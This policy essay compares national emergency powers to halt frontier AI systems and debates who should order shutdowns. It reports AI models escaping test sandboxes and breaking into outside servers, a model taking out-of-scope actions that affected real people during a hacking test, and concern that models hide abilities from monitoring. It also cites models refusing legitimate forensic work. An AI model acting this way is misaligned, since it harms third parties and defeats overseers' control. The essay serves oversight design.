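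The government announced a separate set of measures on 10 November in response to the Medicare breach. A new AI safety regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a model caused harm and the company that developed it hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

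These measures would punish a careless lab but wouldn't stop a running system. Faster reporting would probably help most in an emergency, because the minister can't authorise anything under Part 3A until somebody tells the government about the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) noted that the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. Without the findings, it is hard to judge whether the government chose the right remedies.

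### Britain

In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Several other MPs and the campaign group Control AI also supported it. Control AI's founder said Britain would never be truly sovereign over AI without the ability to switch it off. According to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, the bill was still going through Parliament in July, so the amendment had not become law.

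Sobel's supporters had a reasonable argument about data centres in Britain, but a British minister can't shut down servers in Virginia. Turning off a whole data centre would also cut off its other customers, which might include hospitals. The bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, contains a more selective power. It would bring large data centres under cyber-security regulation and let ministers direct regulated companies to take particular steps against a national security threat, such as isolating a risky system.

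Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to health services, energy, money or communications. The regulations can ban activities and requisition or destroy property, so they could authorise officials to enter a data centre and switch off a system. They must be proportionate, and ministers can make them only if existing law is too slow or too weak to deal with the emergency.

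The king makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if waiting would cause serious damage. They lapse seven days after the government presents them to Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. Courts can strike them down. No government appears to have used this power, even during the Covid pandemic, so officials would draft the rules for a runaway AI system during the emergency.

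The Communications Act 2003 gives ministers a narrower power. They can direct Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, to suspend or restrict a network provider's services to protect public safety or national security. This could disconnect a data centre from the internet, but the AI system inside would keep running.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 is poorly suited to accidents. It lets ministers block or attach conditions to the purchase of a company or of valuable technology, and appoint someone to supervise the business, but only if the danger comes from somebody gaining control of the company or asset. Ministers could use the act if a hostile buyer wanted a British lab or a copy of its weights, but not if a model escaped because of an engineering mistake, since no purchase would be involved.

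### The European Union

The EU has given its powers over frontier models to a regulator rather than a security agency. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If the tests raise serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

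Commission staff can't go into a lab's systems and shut down a model, so none of this is a step-in power. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it makes a decision, though it can act sooner in urgent cases. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Even after a model leaves the EU market, the developer can keep running it on its servers for American customers and its own researchers.

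Developers also have to report serious incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, they have two days to report that a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025.

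By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no power to act on the summer's escapes from tests, which gives the companies a serious defence. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

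The argument for exemption is weaker for models that were already on the EU market when they broke into outside systems. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI would say that it meant to test its models in a sandbox, and the Commission could answer that they ended up on Hugging Face's real servers. The Commission's best argument is probably that the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", and that this duty would mean little if it covered nothing before release. A court would still have to reconcile that duty with the exemption.

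The June export order showed Europeans that they have much less control over American models than the US government does. French politicians from rival parties took the loss of Fable 5 as proof of their country's dependence, and one MP called it a "kill switch". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects that label because Americans lost the two models too. He adds that European authorities would also have come under pressure to act if they had received a credible warning that someone could bypass a model's safeguards. The Commission could have told Anthropic to withdraw Fable from the EU, but it couldn't have taken the model offline worldwide.

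### China

The Chinese government plans for AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need "mass monitoring and prevention", according to Zhang and colleagues. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

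China's details on incident response are mostly in guidance for developers. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued non-binding emergency guidelines for generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend that developers automatically monitor a model's inputs and outputs, prepare for emergencies, respond quickly and review their response afterwards. In the same month the committee added "prevent loss of control" as a principle in its broader safety framework, which isn't binding either.

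Zhang and colleagues think these preparations are underdeveloped. They want regulators to make frontier developers test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to specific precautions if a model becomes dangerously capable. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, goes further. It sets "red lines", such as making biological weapons easier to acquire, and a model that crosses one can face restrictions on its release or further development. Both proposals are mainly about prevention, and Zhang and colleagues compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

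Chinese officials can stop a domestic lab without a detailed AI statute. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a region during a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2009, before that law existed, they cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months. A Chinese lab's managers would probably not refuse an order from senior party officials, and a court would probably not overturn one. This lack of independent checks might also make a lab slower to admit that it had lost control of a system.

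### Reaching a company in the United States

The table compares the quickest relevant power in each place.

| | Who acts | How fast | Who reviews it | What it can reach at an American lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | The home affairs minister; the prime minister and defence minister must also agree before ASD steps in | Within hours if ministers skip consultation | A watchdog and a parliamentary committee afterwards; limited court review | Computers in Australia |
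| Britain | The king on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Within hours or days, once officials have drafted regulations | Parliament within about a week; the courts | Staff and computers in Britain |
| European Union | The European Commission | Usually weeks or months | The EU's courts | Sales in the EU, and money through fines |
| China | Party leaders and state regulators | Probably within hours | Little independent review | Access to Chinese users, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer anyway |

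Foreign officials can't lawfully enter a data centre in Texas without American permission. The Australian act applies to foreign companies and to conduct abroad, but its definition of critical infrastructure excludes computers outside Australia. A fine of A$270,000 also wouldn't give ministers much leverage over OpenAI. The Commission has the strongest financial leverage, because a fine of 3% of a leading lab's turnover could be very large. Britain has the most direct power over a frontier lab's staff, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though Google runs its models in data centres around the world.

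These powers would be much more useful against a copy of a model that had escaped from an American lab and was running abroad. If the copy were attacking Australian hospitals from a data centre in Melbourne whose owner refused to act, ASD could lawfully step in and delete it. If the copy were in Frankfurt, the Commission could do little about the machine running it, and the American lab would have to ask the owner or the German authorities to switch it off.

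## Should security agencies hold these powers?

Australia lets its signals-intelligence agency work inside a company's computers once three ministers have agreed. The two American bills would give the shutdown power to civilian departments, one to Homeland Security and the other to Commerce. But much of the US government's hacking expertise is at the NSA, which already decides which models the voluntary testing scheme covers.

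The argument for giving security agencies the power to command a lab has three premises: a company that has lost control of a system shouldn't be the sole judge of its own case, only bodies such as the NSA have the skills and clearances to judge in its place, and the decision has to be quick and secret. It needs all three, because the first alone would justify a check by any competent outsider.

### A company judging its own case

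In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. It claimed, among other things, that the models probably didn't have strong abilities they could hide. The report also includes a review of the assessment, written by Claude, the model family being assessed.

METR, a research group that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument using only Anthropic's own report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk in July had probably been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher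 risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In METR's view, Anthropic reached the right conclusion on evidence that didn't fully support it. That does limited harm while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, but labs can rely less on that weakness with each better model they release. A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

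Anthropic also missed one of its own incidents. In July it searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth in August, in transcripts the search had overlooked, while collecting material to share with METR. A much wider search then found no other case as serious.

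A lab that has lost control of a system usually wants to regain it, and OpenAI paused its own training twice. But managers may want to pause for less time, or admit less, than the public would like. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), which gives it a financial reason to play down a loss of control. The first premise is therefore sound.

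### Who has the skills

The second premise is strongest when the danger comes from foreign spies. The NSA follows their operations and can tell a lab things that no civilian tester knows. This also supports the November proposal by Feldman and colleagues to make the security of frontier labs a national security responsibility. But protecting a lab from thieves is a different job from deciding when the lab must stop its own system. A civilian department could do either with the NSA's help.

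Civilian testers already do much of the relevant work. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tested models on a simulated multi-step cyber attack. Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. In the United States, CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on a pilot study with four leading companies, including Google and Meta, and examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities has little to do with codebreaking, and METR may have as much practice at it as the NSA.

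The British institute has made a serious mistake of its own. It deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on the incident and no longer enables internet access by default. An intelligence agency could have made the same mistake, and outsiders might never have heard about it.

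Private evaluators have a different problem, because they depend on the company they examine. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's employees and no authority that the company can't revoke. The first two complaints have weakened a little since October, when six METR staff received nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (Kanehiro, 2026), but it can remove confidential details. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions.

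These evaluators lack legal power, but Congress could give that to a civilian inspector. Clearances aren't a great obstacle either, since many people at the Energy Department's national laboratories already hold them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have those laboratories, a civilian standards agency and the defence and intelligence agencies agree on hazard levels for AI. The levels would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyber attacks, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. The NSA would contribute its knowledge but wouldn't make the decisions alone.

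### Speed and secrecy

Officials in any department can act quickly if a statute lets them act before a hearing. The fastest compulsory measure of 2026, the June export order, came from the Commerce Department. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble between Amazon's report of a jailbreak and the order. That left little time to check whether the jailbreak was serious.

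Some secrecy is necessary. A detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards would help other people do it, and a lab that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold. But neither risk justifies hiding which law an order relies on, what kind of danger it addresses or how a company can appeal. Similarly, the rules for search warrants are public, although police don't tell suspects when a search will happen.

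Too much secrecy could also slow the response. If a system were attacking hospitals, hospital technicians, most of whom have no security clearance, would need to know which internet addresses to block. The third premise supports keeping some evidence secret and issuing orders quickly, but it doesn't show that an intelligence agency must issue the orders.

### Rules that companies can't see

The most detailed official complaint about secret rules is a letter that five Democratic senators sent on 3 August (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They gave the administration 30 days to answer nine questions, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked what standards officials use to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, which laws officials intend to rely on, and which agencies decide. They also asked how a company can submit technical evidence or appeal, and how officials distinguish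 an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger.

The senators accepted the need for intervention, writing that the government "cannot be passive" after OpenAI's models escaped their test. But they argued that customers will avoid American models if officials can withdraw them without notice or explanation. They pointed out that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American models kept refusing to help with the forensic work, and suggested that labs may be overcorrecting because they can't see the government's standards. The Hugging Face example is weak evidence, since Anthropic had built anti-hacking filters into Fable before the June order. The senators' general point is stronger, because customers such as banks can't plan around rules they haven't seen.

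Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, makes the related complaint that officials published no threshold or technical finding for the June order, and that Anthropic had no formal way to contest it and no independent reviewer to appeal to. An error in the government's evidence could therefore go uncorrected for as long as officials believed the evidence.

Defenders of secret powers can reply that congressional committees oversee them in private. But Mark Warner, who signed the letter, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). He may have wanted a public answer partly for political reasons, but he would have had less need to ask if private oversight had been working well. Secrecy can also hide favours to companies. *Democrats press White House on still-secret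 AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October two Democratic senators were asking how far the industry had influenced the unpublished testing framework.

### Disfavoured companies and Amodei's proposal

Officials can use a vague power against a company the government dislikes. Rasser notes that Emil Michael had publicly called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" before the June order. Rasser's case for reform doesn't depend on whether the order was retaliatory, though a federal judge later found that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were retaliatory.

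Keeping the power away from the Pentagon would not free it from presidential control. The commerce secretary, who signed the June order, is as easy for the president to dismiss as the defence secretary. Critics of a new agency worry that politicians or the industry would control it. Rasser replies that the government is already vulnerable to such influence, because one company's unverified claims about another can lead to an order. He wants an agency created by statute that applies the same process to every developer.

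Amodei had proposed something similar two days before the June order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, in an essay of 10 June, he called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could hasten the other dangers. He also called for the government to have the power to block a model's deployment, with safeguards against favouritism.

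It is difficult to decide how high to set the bar for blocking a company's AI systems. A draft bill from Anthropic leaked in the autumn, and the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that it seemed to create "an enormously high bar" for the executive to do so. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. A high bar protects a lab that the president dislikes, but it also protects a lab whose model is dangerous. Anthropic also has an interest in how its own regulator will work.

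Congress could ease this conflict by requiring stronger evidence for longer orders. Officials could issue an order lasting a few days on reasonable suspicion, but would need much stronger evidence to extend it. This would limit how long a hostile official could hurt a company.

### An agency with its own uses for a model

The NSA's two jobs, protecting American computers and spying on foreign ones, can conflict. For more than five years the agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to spy on foreign targets without telling Microsoft. It warned the company only in early 2017, after someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when attackers used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England.

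The NSA reportedly already uses Mythos to look for such flaws in foreign networks. If the NSA alone could halt models, its officials might keep one for their own use, or avoid halting a lab whose system was useful to them, even after warning signs. Several agencies decide together whether the government should disclose a flaw, but the NSA provides the secretariat for this process and most of the decisions are secret.

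This conflict of interest is a reason to have somebody else make the final decision, preferably after hearing from the lab.

### Whether labs would still report

A lab might delay reporting an incident if the report could lead officials to shut down its main product. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, faced a similar problem in 1975 when it asked pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so from 1976 NASA collected the reports and removed the names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, although the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

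This scheme's anonymity would hardly work for AI, because there are so few frontier labs that officials could often guess which one had sent a report. But Congress could copy the waiver, so that a lab that reported promptly would avoid fines even if it had to stop the system. Congress would also need to set penalties for hiding an incident. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust require the industry to work with the government. Labs are more likely to cooperate if reporting an incident doesn't automatically put their business at risk.

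### Three designs

Congress could let a security agency act in secret. The NSA's director would use classified criteria to decide when a system had to stop, and would give the order directly.

It could choose **a civilian regulator with classified advice**. The United States already reviews foreign purchases of American companies in roughly this way, through a committee called CFIUS. The Treasury chairs it, and the Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat but has no vote. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the president made it give up wind farms near a Navy site, though the government could keep the classified evidence secret. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also let the government block a model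 and would place a duty of care on AI companies.

Or it could require **a court or independent board to confirm the order within days**, whoever gave it. In the United States, the attorney general can begin emergency surveillance without a judge's approval, but the government must apply to a special court within seven days. In Britain, a judicial commissioner has three working days to decide whether to approve an urgent surveillance warrant.

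### In a fast emergency

Suppose a lab's system starts breaking into hospitals on a Saturday night. The NSA has staff on watch day and night, so its director could probably decide how to respond within an hour. But if its analysts blamed the wrong lab's model, a secret order would make it harder for anyone else to correct the mistake. In July, even Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

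A civilian regulator could warn the hospitals openly and might already know whom to call at the lab. It would lose hours if it had to wait for classified advice, so the law should let it give an order first and consult afterwards. It would also need technical staff on duty, because otherwise the NSA would probably make the decision, effectively, with the regulator signing whatever it recommended.

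Requiring a court to confirm an order after it takes effect doesn't delay the initial response. With only a few days to consider technical evidence, a judge would usually defer to the officials, so this check would mostly catch obvious abuses. Irreversible steps need a stricter rule. Officials should need approval before deleting the only copy of a model's weights, because a lab can't recover them afterwards, whereas it can restart a model that was paused in error.

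### In a slow dispute

Suppose the NSA's tests suggest that an unreleased model is too good at hacking. The lab disagrees, and nobody has been hurt. A secret process would protect the details of the software flaws the model can find, but the lab couldn't correct a faulty test it wasn't allowed to see, and other labs would learn nothing about where the limit was.

A civilian regulator could hear both sides and publish its reasons, keeping the dangerous details in a classified annex. Labs would gradually learn from its decisions what to expect. But it might take months to decide and face heavy lobbying, while the lab's researchers kept using the model. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asks for binding, government-written safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Both would give the regulator a firmer basis for its decisions than its own opinion.

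A federal judge would be harder to pressure than either agency, because the president can't dismiss judges. But courts often defer to the executive on national security, especially when they hear only one side. From 1979 to 2012, the surveillance court rejected 11 of almost 34,000 applications. Unlike the target of surveillance, who normally can't do either, a lab would at least know about the order and could send its own lawyers and engineers. A board of technical experts would understand the evidence better than a judge, but many of those experts have worked for the labs, own shares in them or have friends there. Gyges's complaint about METR would apply to them too.

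The best arrangement probably combines these designs. A civilian regulator would give the order, the NSA would supply analysis, and a court with technical advisers would review the order within a week. This would be a little slower than letting the NSA act alone, but mistakes would be much easier to correct.

None of these checks would apply to an informal request, which is how the NSA reportedly got the labs to pause their encryption research. In their letter, the senators asked how officials record the changes they request from a company, including informal requests made under threat of export controls. Congress could require officials to record every such request in writing and send a copy to the court or board that reviews formal orders.
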